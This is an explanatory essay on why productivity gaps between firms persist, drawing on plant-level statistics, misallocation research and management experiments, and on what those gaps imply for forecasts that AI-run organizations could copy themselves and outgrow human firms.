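# What persistent productivity gaps between firms imply for forecasts of AI-driven growth

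## Productivity gaps and the question they raise about AI-run firms

Productivity is the amount a producer makes from the resources it uses. Firms in the same industry, with similar staff and machines, often differ a good deal in productivity, and the more productive ones can stay ahead for years. In the average US manufacturing industry, a plant near the top makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. Economists have spent decades asking why the less productive firms do not copy the better ones, or lose all their customers to them.

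The question now matters for forecasts of AI's economic effects. Some forecasters expect organizations in which AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, do both the work and the managing. The owner could copy such an organization like any other software, so these forecasters think it would avoid whatever stops good practices from spreading among human firms, and would outgrow them. Other forecasters expect it to face the same obstacles as human firms.

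### Measuring a firm's productivity

Labour productivity is output or value added per worker or per hour. Value added is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined (labour, capital such as buildings and machines, energy and materials).

Suppose two bakeries on opposite sides of a town each employ ten people, own four identical ovens and buy the same flour. The east bakery sells 1,000 loaves a day. The west bakery sells 800, because its staff start the dough late and sometimes burn a tray. Labour productivity is 100 loaves per worker in the east and 80 in the west. Since the inputs are identical, the east bakery's TFP is also 25% higher.

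Now suppose the west bakery replaces five of its bakers with a kneading machine and still sells 800 loaves. Its labour productivity doubles to 160. But if the machine costs as much per day as the five bakers did, the bakery spends the same amount to make the same bread, so its TFP is unchanged. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the same point in *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, using the example of companies that dig trenches by hand or with an excavator. Similarly, a firm that replaces its staff with rented AI agents can report enormous labour productivity but ordinary TFP, because the computing power behind the agents also costs money.

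Output is Y = A × F(K, L, M), where F is what the industry's technology yields from capital K, labour L and materials M, and A is the firm's TFP. To work out A, economists divide output by a weighted combination of the inputs, often basing the weights on each input's share of costs. A therefore includes whatever they fail to measure. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) calls TFP in some ways "a measure of our ignorance". Skilled bakers, a better recipe and clever scheduling all raise A. So do high prices, since most records give sales in money, not loaves. A bakery in a railway station that charges 20% more for the same bread looks 20% more productive, but an owner who copied its methods in another town would not get the same gain.

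Economists often summarize the productivity gaps within an industry with the 90-10 ratio, which is productivity at the 90th percentile of firms or plants divided by productivity at the 10th. Using these percentiles keeps a few extreme values from distorting the ratio. The most productive firms in an industry are called its frontier firms.

Persistence is how much of a firm's lead or lag this year remains in later years. Economists usually estimate it by regressing each firm's TFP on its own TFP a year earlier. If the coefficient were 0.5, a bakery 20% ahead of its industry would on average be about 10% ahead next year and 5% ahead the year after. A coefficient near 1 would mean that leads hardly fade, and one near 0 would mean that they almost disappear within a year, on average.

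Gaps can shrink in two ways. One is diffusion, the spread of a technology or practice from firms that have it to firms that lack it. Suppose the west bakery's staff learn from the east bakery to start the dough on time, and catch up. The town's output rises from 1,800 loaves to 2,000, or about 11%. The other is reallocation, the movement of customers, workers and capital from less to more productive firms, which includes the entry of new firms and the exit of old ones. If the east bakery takes over the west bakery's staff, ovens and customers, the town gains the same 11%, provided the east bakery's owner can make the new site run as well as the old one. That requires replication, which means reproducing the firm's way of working in a new unit without losing performance. Much of what the firm must reproduce is organization capital, durable know-how held in routines and structure rather than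 in any one worker.

After the takeover, the east bakery's sales have doubled, while the town has gained 11%. A firm can grow very fast without raising the output of the economy around it by a comparable amount. The gain ends once both sites use the best known methods. This kind of one-time rise in output is called a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate, which would require the bakers to keep finding better methods faster than they used to. The two are hard to tell apart while they are under way, because an 11% gain spread over ten years adds about one percentage point a year to growth during that decade.

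### AI tools, AI-native firms and AI-run organizations

A great deal of confusion comes from using one phrase, "AI company", for very different things.

Most firms that have AI use it as a tool. A bakery manager, for example, might ask a chatbot to draft the staff rota and then edit the draft. People still make the decisions, and the firm's organization stays the same. The heaviest users of AI need not be frontier firms, because a manager can consult a chatbot often and still run the business badly.

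An AI-native firm also has human staff, but its founders built it around AI from the start. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, distinguish a process channel, in which AI changes how people work inside the firm, from a product channel, in which AI becomes part of what the firm sells. A start-up that sells bakeries a program for predicting tomorrow's demand would be using the product channel. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) classifies such ventures as starting at the leading edge of AI development, rather than moving towards it over time, because AI development is their business. They can lose that position when rivals imitate what they built or suppliers start selling it off the shelf.

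In an AI-run organization, AI agents make the operating and management decisions, though people may still do the physical work and own the shares. *MiniCorp* (2026) calls the ability this would take "organizational autonomy". Agents would have to set the company's direction, make business decisions under uncertainty, coordinate work across roles and keep the company profitable over time, which goes well beyond finishing an assigned task. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool. They also describe a five-stage scheme from OpenAI that puts agents able to act for several days at stage three, and systems able to function as entire organizations only at stage five.

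The argument about copying applies to AI-run organizations. A human-run firm with excellent AI tools can copy the tools to a second site in an afternoon, but its managers and habits are as hard to reproduce as before. Evidence that the heaviest AI users are pulling ahead, or that office chatbots have disappointing results, therefore supports conclusions about AI-run organizations only with further assumptions.

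### The inference from gaps to runaway firms

Forecasters who expect AI-run organizations to pull away from everyone else reason roughly like this:

1. Firms in the same narrow industry differ greatly in productivity.
2. The differences last for years.
3. They last because good practice is hard to copy, both between firms and inside them.
4. Software, unlike a human organization, copies perfectly.
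5. An AI-run organization could therefore spread its best version to every unit, pass each improvement on to all of them, and compound its lead.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, working with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, set out a version of this in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He was 25% sure that it roughly described how such firms would work. An earlier source of the idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that companies compete and die much as animals do, but resemble their "parents" too loosely for selection to accumulate improvements.

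The argument depends mostly on the word "because" in the third step. *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) gives four types of explanation for slow copying. Managers may not know they are behind, may know it but not know what to do, may know what to do but lack the incentive, or may try hard and still fail to change the organization. Copying software would handle the last problem well, since a new copy has no old habits to unlearn. It would help much less in an organization that does not know it is behind. Perfect copying also reproduces mistakes, and Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent, within and across firms, may all go wrong in the same way at the same time.

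The inference also assumes that copying is easy within a firm and hard for its rivals. If every bakery can rent the same excellent agents, best practice spreads, the productivity gaps close, and no bakery outgrows the others. Consumers would get cheaper bread, but that is a level effect, a one-time gain rather than faster growth. Patel argues that firms would guard their industry-specific knowledge and data, which would replace talented staff as the thing rivals cannot get. That may be right, but it is an additional assumption.

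### The rival inference

Forecasters on the other side can accept that the gaps are large and persistent and that software copies perfectly. But they argue that the gaps last because of customers, law, physical capital, bottlenecks and coordination, which copying does not change, so an AI-run organization would face the same limits as a human-run one.

Customers are the first explanation to consider because they can sustain productivity gaps even when every manager is competent. Syverson shows how with a simple model in which firms pay a fee to enter an industry and only then learn how productive they are. Firms too unproductive to cover their fixed costs leave. Each remaining firm has a limit to how large it can profitably grow, because each extra unit of labour brings in less revenue than the last, as costs rise or the firm has to cut its price to find more buyers. More productive firms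 grow larger, but they don't take the whole market, so less productive firms survive.

Whether perfect copying would upset this arrangement depends on what keeps the good firm from growing. If the east bakery has one shop because its owner cannot watch two, copies of the owner would remove that limit and the inference holds. If it has one shop because half the town prefers the west bakery's rye, copies of the owner would not sell more bread. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which case is more common.

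Regulation is also an outside force. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, distinguishes "levers" that managers can use from features of the market or legal environment that they mostly cannot change. AI-run organizations face a more basic legal difficulty. A company has to be able to sign contracts, sue and be sued. Hadfield and Koh note that the identity and registration systems that make this possible for people and firms do not yet exist for AI agents.

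Physical capital is the most obvious limit. Even with a copied manager, somebody has to buy and install ovens and wait for the building permit. Ovens can also be a bottleneck, a necessary input or task that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits total output. Once a bakery's four ovens are running at capacity, better planning cannot increase the number of loaves.

The remaining limit is coordination, and one theoretical model bears on both inferences. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) splits ability into competence, or skill at the work itself, and coordination, or skill at working with others. In its model, doubling everyone's competence doubles output per worker at every firm size. But it doesn't change the best size, where output per worker peaks, because only coordination affects that. In the worked example, the best size is 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1, where c is the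 members' average coordination score. A score of 0.75 gives a firm of six, and a score of 0.95 gives a firm of 34. At 1 or above there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as members are added.

The numbers are illustrative, but the structure is helpful. An owner who can run unlimited copies of a brilliant worker with middling coordination ends up with the output of many small firms rather than one giant firm. Imas and colleagues list reasons why AI agents might coordinate better than people: copies of one model share the same internal representations, can hand over their complete working files and can pursue a common objective. They treat whether agents cross the threshold as an open empirical question. One practical sign would be the share of an organization's working time that goes into communicating and managing rather than producing. If this coordination share climbs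 steeply as the owner adds agents, the organization is reaching the same limit that human firms reach.

### What evidence could settle it

Business records, especially the files in which statistical agencies track individual plants over time, can show whether productivity gaps are large and whether they last. They are less useful for identifying causes, because a lead that comes from good practices looks much the same in TFP as one that comes from a good location. Experiments that teach better management practices to randomly chosen firms are more informative about causes. Researchers can see whether those firms improve, which would mean the gap was partly due to know-how, and whether neighbouring firms then adopt the practices.

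Chains, franchises and copied factories show how well firms can replicate themselves without AI. If human-run firms with good manuals already reproduce their performance across branches, then difficulty in copying cannot fully explain why productivity gaps last, and where those firms stopped growing is a clue to the other reasons.

Surveys, usage records and randomized trials of AI inside firms mostly cover human organizations with better tools. They show whether AI is spreading and whether it narrows or widens productivity gaps between firms, which helps in estimating how long a firm could keep a lead based on AI. Direct evidence about AI-run organizations has to come from trials in which agents run something, such as a shop or a simulated company. Those trials can help show whether AI-run organizations do anything worth copying yet, and how the coordination share changes as the number of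 agents grows.

Growth models address whether compounding firms would make the whole economy grow faster, and bottlenecks across the economy matter in these models too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only after automation has reached the vast majority of the economy's "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. If so, faster growth could be a long way off even if every step of the argument about firms is correct.

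## Business records: how large the gaps are and how long they last

Most of what economists know about productivity gaps comes from government forms. Agencies such as the US Census Bureau ask manufacturing plants for their sales, payroll, hours, equipment and purchases, and approved researchers can use each plant's answers to compare plants that make similar products. The agencies mainly wanted national totals, and Syverson points out that learning about individual firms was a side benefit. The forms therefore usually leave out information researchers would like, such as each plant's prices and how good its managers are.

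### From a census form to a productivity figure

Take a bread factory that reports $10 million of sales. It spends $3 million on labour and $5 million on flour, energy and other materials, and its ovens and buildings cost it $2 million a year. A researcher first adjusts the sales for price changes in the industry, so that inflation doesn't pass for extra bread. The next step is to combine the inputs, usually with a formula like this:

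TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

Here Y is adjusted sales, and the exponents are the weights on capital, labour and materials. If b is 0.3, 10% more labour yields about 3% more output. Syverson explains that cost shares, in this case 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, are the right weights if firms minimize costs and doubling every input doubles output. A rival factory with the same sales, ovens and materials but 10% more labour would have about 3% lower TFP.

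Finally, the researcher takes the natural logarithm of each plant's TFP and subtracts the industry average. A log gap of 0.5 between two plants means that one is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as productive as the other.

Some measurement choices can create a gap where none exists. Capital usually means the value of buildings and machines in the company's accounts, so a factory that still uses ovens it wrote off years ago appears to have almost no capital, and its TFP looks high. Labour can mean headcount, hours or the wage bill, and only the wage bill reflects workers' skill.

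### How large the gaps are

In US manufacturing, Syverson found that the logged TFP of the 90th and 10th percentile plants in an industry differed by 0.651 on average, which means the 90th percentile plant's TFP was about 1.92 times the 10th's (e^0.651 ≈ 1.92). The gap had a standard deviation of 0.173 across industries. The ratio would be about 2.3 in an industry one standard deviation above the average, and still about 1.6 in an industry one standard deviation below it.

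The gaps are larger in China and India, though the published figures conflict. Syverson's earlier survey put the ratio at more than 5-to-1 in both countries, citing *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow 2008), which gives 4.9 for China and 5.0 for India. In a 2017 lecture reported by the Becker Friedman Institute, Syverson put the ratio at 3-to-1 in China and 5-to-1 in India. The lecture's figure for China may come from another source, but about 5 is better supported.

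Hsieh and Klenow also ran the same calculation on US plants and got 3.3, which is the fair comparison for India's 5.0, rather than Syverson's 1.92. The contrast between rich and poor countries is therefore smaller than it first looks. The two US figures probably differ in large part because Syverson counts materials as an input and compares total sales, while Hsieh and Klenow use value added, which is sales minus materials. Suppose two bakeries each spend $60 on flour and $40 on wages and ovens, and one sells $100 of bread while the other sells $110. The second bakery is 10% ahead in sales per dollar of all inputs, but 25% ahead in value added, with $50 against $40.

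All these ratios are based on sales, so high prices could be inflating them. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson tested this in 2008 using physical output from about a dozen industries with nearly uniform products. For these goods, sales figures understated the gaps in physical productivity, because more efficient plants tended to charge less. Hsieh and Klenow quote a standard deviation of around 0.22 for the log of physical productivity in that study, which implies a 90-10 ratio of about 1.75 if the logs are normally distributed. Price remains a serious problem for branded or customized goods, which lack comparable units to count.

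The newest official figures are an experimental series that two US agencies publish together, which they describe in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project*. It covers 86 manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. The agencies' charts compare the 75th percentile plant with the 25th, a narrower span than the 90-10 ratio. Converted from logs, the averages across industries are:

| Ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile plant | 1987 | 2021 |
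|---|---|---|
| TFP, every plant counted equally | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| TFP, plants weighted by their inputs | 1.58 | 1.63 |
| Labour productivity, every plant counted equally | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Labour productivity, plants weighted by their hours | 2.13 | 2.55 |

These gaps are wider than Syverson's. If log productivity follows a bell curve, a 75-25 ratio of 1.70 corresponds to a 90-10 ratio of about 2.7. Part of the difference is probably that the industries here are broader, since the older classification Syverson used split manufacturing into several hundred industries. The gaps also vary a lot by industry. In 2021 the 75-25 ratio for TFP was 1.80 among beverage makers and 1.31 among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers.

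The gap in labour productivity has grown much more than the gap in TFP, at least among the plants that account for most of the work. Much of the widening therefore probably comes from some plants using more machinery or bought-in materials per hour of work, rather than getting more out of the same inputs.

In 2025 the agencies added retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)*. The retail series covers only output per hour, every five years from 1987 to 2017, but it separates variation among one company's stores from variation between companies. Both series end before generative AI reached most workplaces, so they can serve as a baseline for AI's effects but don't yet capture any effects.

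### How long a lead lasts

Estimates of the year-to-year persistence coefficient are usually about 0.6 to 0.8, according to Syverson. With a coefficient of r, a fraction rⁿ of the average lead remains after n years, so the half-life is ln(0.5) / ln(r). The half-life is 1.4 years for a coefficient of 0.6 and 3.1 years for 0.8.

Taken literally, this means that gaps are not very persistent. A plant that starts out 1.92 times as productive as another would be only 1.05 to 1.24 times as productive after five years. Hsieh and Klenow ran a similar regression on a measure of plant profitability and got coefficients of 0.81 for the US, 0.79 for China and 0.84 for India, which imply half-lives of roughly three to four years. Leads faded at about the same speed in all three countries, even though the gaps differed in size.

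There are two good reasons to think that true leads last longer than this.

Errors in the records can make productivity leads seem to fade faster than they do. A factory that miscounts its stock one December may look unusually productive that year and then fall back to its usual position the next, which the regression counts as a lead that faded. If true leads kept 90% of their size each year, but new errors each year made up 22% of the variation in measured TFP, the regression would estimate that leads keep only about 70% (0.9 × 0.78). The apparent half-life would be 1.9 years, compared with a true half-life of 6.6 years.

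The other reason is that some differences may be permanent. A plant may have a better site or a better founding team, as well as temporary good and bad years. If half the variation is permanent and the rest keeps only 40% of its size each year, the one-year coefficient is again 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. But about half of the average lead never goes away.

| Share of the true average lead that remains after | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
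|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fading, coefficient 0.7 | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| Slow fading hidden by yearly errors | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| Half permanent, half quick to fade | 70% | 53% | 51% | 50% |

A regression over one year can't tell these cases apart. Economists need to follow the same plants for longer or look at other features of the records. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020) fitted a model to US plants in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, and their results give some support to the permanent case. The model could match both the wide spread in productivity and the modest yearly changes in plants' inputs only if permanent differences accounted for more than four fifths of the variation. However, the economists assumed how fast the temporary part fades, and "productivity" in their model includes how much customers like the product.

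Errors can also make leads look longer than they are. A plant that leaves the same costs off its form every year will look highly productive every year. The regression also includes only plants that exist in both years, which distorts the results because the worst performers drop out when they close. This selection effect is fairly weak, though. Hsieh and Klenow found that a US plant with 63% less revenue per unit of input than another had only a 1.1% higher probability of closing.

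These coefficients are all below 1, so even a long-lasting lead shrinks on average. A lead that compounds, as some forecasters expect for AI-run organizations, would need a coefficient above 1.

### Gaps as a sign that good firms can't grow

Those who predict runaway firms from productivity gaps assume that the gaps exist because other firms fail to copy good practice. Hsieh and Klenow instead interpret gaps in revenue productivity as a sign that something stops good firms from growing.

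In their model, each firm sells its own variety of a product, and its price falls as it sells more. Without obstacles, an efficient firm should keep hiring workers and buying machines until a dollar of inputs brings in the same revenue there as at any other firm. Firms could then differ enormously in physical productivity and still have the same revenue TFP. So when one firm's revenue TFP stays high, the model implies that some obstacle is keeping it from growing. Perhaps it can't borrow, the state caps its size, or a rival survives on cheap loans from a government bank.

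Hsieh and Klenow estimated how much manufacturing TFP would rise in China and India if workers and capital moved between existing plants until gaps in revenue per unit of input were no wider than in the US. They used records on roughly 40,000 Indian plants a year from 1987 to 1994 and between 100,000 and 200,000 Chinese firms a year from 1998 to 2005. TFP would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India, even if no plant became more efficient. That would close about half of China's TFP gap with the US and about a third of India's, fractions that Klenow (2022) repeats in lecture slides. Klenow also counts the persistence of these revenue gaps among the main facts about misallocation, or resources being in the wrong firms.

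The exact percentages depend heavily on how readily customers switch between similar products, which Hsieh and Klenow had to assume. When they raised that parameter from 3 to 5, both within the usual range of estimates, the gain from removing China's gaps altogether rose from 87% to 184%. They also could not identify most of the obstacles. State-owned plants in China had revenue TFP 41% below that of private domestic ones, which fits the idea that subsidies keep weak plants in business. But ownership, age, size and region together explained less than 10% of the variation in revenue TFP in China and less than 5% in India.

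Still, this logic is a problem for anyone who infers the value of copying directly from revenue gaps, because a perfect copy of a manager would not get the firm a loan.

### Are the best firms pulling away?

If productivity gaps between firms have been widening, the leading firms may already be overcoming whatever used to hold them back. The best known evidence comes from three OECD economists, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016), who found that the most productive firms kept improving after the late 1990s while the others stalled. Labour productivity at the most productive manufacturing firms grew by 2.8% a year.

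The OECD's *The best versus the rest* reproduces the full analysis, which covers 24 countries from the early 2000s and defines the frontier as the top 5% of firms in each sector and year. The widening gap in labour productivity came mostly from revenue TFP rather than extra capital. Rising mark-ups, the margin between a firm's price and its costs, accounted for less than a third of the widening in the revenue TFP gap. The gap grew most in computing and information services, where the top 2% of firms also pulled away from the rest of the top 5%.

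The economists also found that overall TFP did worse in the industries where the gap widened most. If the gap had widened only because the leaders were improving faster, those industries should have done better. They concluded that diffusion to the other firms had probably slowed, either because new technology demands more know-how that firms can't write down, or because markets had become less competitive. They estimated that the gap might have widened by up to 50% less if governments had opened retail and professional services to competition as much as they had telecommunications. If diffusion did slow, the widening gap may be a poor preview of what AI-run organizations will do, even though digital firms can already copy software and serve the whole world.

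This study also has limits as a basis for predicting that leading firms will keep pulling further ahead. The economists picked the top 5% afresh every year, so the frontier could rise even if each firm's lead fades and other firms take its place. The sectors are also broad, so a firm may look far ahead partly because it is in a different line of business.

US records show less widening in TFP. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the average log gap between manufacturing plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles, weighted by their inputs, rose only from 0.472 in 2001 to 0.489 in 2021. This result and the OECD study's can both be right, because the OECD study includes services and looks at the extreme top, but leading firms are clearly not pulling away everywhere.

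### How much of the gap survives better measurement

One criticism is that TFP leaves out intangible inputs. Syverson notes that the main explanations inside a firm, including management, experience and research, are essentially inputs that standard data omit or mismeasure. A bakery that spent ten years training its staff paid for that know-how just as it paid for its ovens. If the statistics counted organization capital among the inputs, the bakery's lead in TFP would shrink. Its lead would also be less puzzling, because know-how can last as long as the firm maintains it. But a rival would still be just as far behind, so this criticism changes what the gap means more than whether it exists.

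Skill is the only such input that the wage bill can partly capture, and it does not seem to explain much of the gaps. When Hsieh and Klenow measured labour by headcount instead of wages, China's potential gain from better allocation fell from 30.5% to 25.6%. If unmeasured skill had caused the gaps, ignoring wages should have widened them.

The criticism that the records are faulty is more damaging. Bils and colleagues found a way to estimate the effect of such errors. Suppose a factory uses inputs worth 100 and sells 100, but its form overstates sales by 50 every year, so it looks 50% more productive than it is. If the factory expands its inputs and true sales by 10%, its recorded sales rise from 150 to 160, or only 6.7%. Recorded sales have grown two thirds as fast as inputs, and multiplying the recorded 150 by two thirds gives the true 100. So if recorded sales respond weakly when plants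 that look highly productive expand, some of their apparent advantage is an error in the records.

"Misallocation or Mismeasurement?" sorts plants into ten groups by revenue TFP to test for measurement error, which makes sales respond less to inputs in plants whose revenue TFP is overstated. In India, 10% more input went with 10.9% more sales in the lowest group and 8.8% more in the highest, compared with 10.5% and 5.4% in the US. After correcting for measurement error, real differences in revenue TFP made up 70–76% of the measured variance in India but only 27–43% in the US, where the share was lowest in the final years, 2006 to 2013. The estimated gain from perfect allocation fell from 111% to 89% in India and from 123% to 49% in the US. The correction also removed about two thirds of an apparent long decline in how well the US allocates resources. Claims that gaps are widening, including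 the OECD's, therefore call for caution, because controlling for mark-ups and capital would not remove errors that grow over time.

If 27–43% of the variance is real, the log gap shrinks to between 52% and 66% of its measured size, because variance is the square of the spread. This lowers Syverson's US ratio from 1.92 to about 1.4–1.5. The same calculation lowers India's ratio from 5.0 to about 4. These figures are approximate because Bils and colleagues used different years, industries and weights from the studies that produced the original ratios.

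The true US figure could be lower still. On simulated data with errors as large as those in US records, the method attributed 24% of the variance in the most recent period to real differences, when the right answer was 1.5%. On the other hand, the method can't distinguish a recording error from a fixed overhead cost, so it may count some real differences between firms as errors.

The correction also applies mainly to revenue per unit of input, which in this kind of model measures the obstacles to a firm's growth. Even if the revenue gap vanished, plants could still differ greatly in how well they make things. Industries where output is measured in physical units are a better guide to those differences, and their 90-10 ratio was about 1.75. Prices can't explain that ratio, but errors in reported inputs could explain part of it.

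## Management experiments: why better practice spreads slowly

Because business records rarely show why some plants do far better than others, economists have run experiments that change how some factories work. They choose these factories by lottery, so the ones that get help should on average resemble the ones that don't, and any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the help. If the change is profitable, the researchers can also ask why the firm hadn't made it on its own.

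### Scoring management by telephone

The experiments followed the World Management Survey, which the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen began in the 2000s. Interviewers telephone a plant manager, ask open questions about how the plant runs, and score each of its monitoring, target-setting and incentive practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A plant that learns of defects only when customers complain would score near 1 for monitoring, and one that logs every defect and reviews the log each day would score near 5. The managers don't know that the interviewer is scoring them, and the interviewers don't know how well the firm is doing.

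*Does Management Matter* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) reports average management scores of 3.33 for 751 US manufacturers, 2.69 for Indian ones and 2.67 for those in Brazil and China. India's average is low largely because it has many very badly run firms.

*The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2014), a review of the survey evidence, attributes about a quarter of TFP gaps, both between and within countries, to management practices. In US manufacturing, Syverson found a log gap of 0.651 between plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles, which makes the better plant 92% more productive. A quarter of that log gap is 0.163, so if management were the only difference between the two plants, the better one would be about 18% more productive.

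The correlation between management scores and firm performance could mislead in two ways. Successful firms may find it easier to attract good managers, or a practice that scores badly may suit a firm's circumstances. Where wages are very low, for example, mending faulty cloth by hand may be cheaper than running a quality control system. An experiment can address both objections because the researchers decide which firms get the better practices and then measure whether those practices are profitable.

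### Consultants in Indian weaving mills

The best known experiment took place in cotton mills in two textile towns near Mumbai. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does management matter*, gave randomly chosen mills free help from a large international consulting firm. The textile firms were all family businesses and averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales.

The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as maintaining machines on a schedule, recording why each machine broke down, keeping the floor tidy, and counting defects by shift, loom and design. Treatment mills had a month of diagnosis, followed by four months of help adopting the practices. Control mills had only the month of diagnosis, which the researchers needed to collect data from them.

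Productivity in the treated mills rose by 17% in the first year compared with the control mills. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of business support, in the short run defects fell by about a third, stocks fell by about a sixth, and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose more than output because the mills also used fewer inputs. Fewer defects mean less wasted yarn and less mending, and smaller stocks tie up less capital. Within three years the treated firms had also opened more plants.

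The exact size of the gain is uncertain. The 2010 draft of *Does Management Matter* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues) put it at 15%, and the 2011 draft put it at 11%. The estimates all come from the same trial, which had data on only 28 plants in 17 firms. With so few firms, one or two lucky ones could distort the result, so the economists used a permutation test. If the consulting had no effect, it would not matter which firms were labeled "treated". The test therefore reassigns the labels in every possible way, 12,376 in all for eleven treated firms and six controls, and counts how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the real one. This helps rule out luck as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold outside weaving.

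The consultants telephoned 66 firms, of which 34 were interested and 17 agreed to take part. The 17 had almost the same assets and management scores as the other 49, which reduces the concern about selection. But they were willing to give the project a day a week of their senior managers' time, and firms unwilling to do that might gain less.

The consulting cost the researchers about $75,000 per treated plant, at half the usual rates. A mill buying it on the open market would have paid about $250,000. Since annual profits rose by about $325,000, a mill would have recovered even the full fee in roughly nine months.

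The economists concluded that the mills had not already made these changes mainly because they lacked information. Many owners had never heard of practices such as stock targets and written operating procedures, or did not see how they would help. Others said that their quality was as good as that of other local firms, so they did not need quality control. The 2010 draft gives other reasons as well. Some directors kept meaning to make the changes but never found the time, while others disagreed about whether the changes would be profitable, or were caught up in family quarrels.

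The draft also explains why the better mills had not driven the worse ones out of business. Owners feared that a manager from outside the family would steal from them, perhaps by buying yarn from a friend at an inflated price and taking a cut, so each factory needed a trusted male relative in charge. The best predictor of a firm's size was the number of men in the family, and the best-managed firm had only one plant because its founder had no brothers or sons.

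These owners had the same problem as the baker who can't watch two shops at once. Copied managers would have helped them only if they trusted the copies with the purchasing. The trial suggests that better information can partly replace family ties. Once the mills kept proper records, owners could check on their plant managers and gave them more say over hiring, pay and investment.

### What was left nine years later

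Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) went back to the mills nine years after the experiment. In *Do Management Interventions Last*, they found that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used far more than the control plants did. If the mills lost practices at a steady rate, they dropped about 7% of the remaining ones each year.

That is slow compared with the half-lives of 1.4 to 3.1 years that the usual persistence coefficients imply for productivity leads. Management practices are not the same as productivity, but if good management lasts about a decade, it could be one of the persistent differences between firms that tend not to show up in year-to-year productivity figures.

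Practices had often spread between plants within the same firm, but few had spread between firms, even though the firms were close together and made similar cloth. This difference is direct evidence of slow diffusion.

Missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at the control mills, yet nine years later those mills still lagged well behind the ones that had also received four months of practical help. According to Innovation Growth Lab, mills that got only the diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings and clearly defined roles. The practical help made much of the difference.

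### A retracted study of Italian firms

Economists used to have a second source on how long better management lasts. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) described a 1950s US programme that took Italian managers on training trips to American firms and gave other Italian firms modern machines. Firms left out because of an unexpected budget cut served as a comparison group. Firms that sent managers supposedly did better for at least fifteen years, while the gains from machines levelled off.

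The *American Economic Review* retracted Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* on 1 December 2026, after an investigation that began in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). Cantoni (2026), in a comment with the same title as the paper, found that the programme was substantially smaller than the paper claimed and could not locate the records of the firms and people who took part. The Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026) reports the journal's findings. A font specialist concluded that nine of ten images of supposed 1950s documents contained text from the digital era. The editor looked for the original sources of two images, and neither matched. Giorcelli contests the retraction.

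Other researchers had cited the paper hundreds of times, so readers will keep finding its results in older reviews. Those results should not count as evidence here. Without them, the experimental evidence that better management lasts for many years comes mostly from 17 Indian firms.

### A cutting tool that workers did not want

Sometimes the people who would have to use a new method have good reasons to avoid it. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2015; journal version 2017) studied this among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. A traditional football has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a sharp-edged metal stamp called a die. Hexagons fit together without gaps but regular pentagons don't, so cutting pentagons wastes material. The economists invented a die that places the pentagons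 closer together and wastes less.

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, gives the sample as 132 firms. The economists gave the die to 35 firms, cash to 18 and nothing to the other 79. They included the cash group to test whether firms merely lacked money. The die would have saved nearly every firm money, yet 15 months later only a handful were using it.

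The economists suspected that firms were slow to adopt the new die because of how they paid their workers. Most cutters earned a fixed amount per piece, and the die slowed them down, at least at first. If a cutter earns one rupee a panel and cuts 1,000 panels a day, a die that makes the work 10% slower reduces the cutter's pay by 100 rupees a day, while the owner keeps all the savings on leather. Some workers told owners that the die was no good, and the owners, who did not do the cutting, had little reason to doubt them.

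The economists then ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the die. At a random half of them, they offered one cutter and one printer (who prints the design on the panels) about a month's wages if they could show the owner that they knew how to use it. This sum was small for a firm, and it significantly raised adoption. The result supports the idea that workers' interests were hindering adoption, but the payment both made up for the workers' lost earnings and got them to demonstrate to the owner that the die worked. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed, and it involved only about 30 firms.

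### Learning from other firms and from colleagues

Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2022), in *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, tested a cheaper way to give firms the kind of practical help used in the Indian trial. They studied 159 makers of car parts in Colombia. One third of the firms got consultants to themselves, one third shared consultants in small groups, and the rest served as controls. Sharing cost about a third as much, and both versions raised the firms' use of good practices by about the same amount, 8 to 10 percentage points. There was also some evidence that the firms in groups grew over the next three years.

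Competitors can learn together if someone organizes it. Before the trial, these firms were in the same industry and country and could have met at any time, but an outsider with funding had to bring them together.

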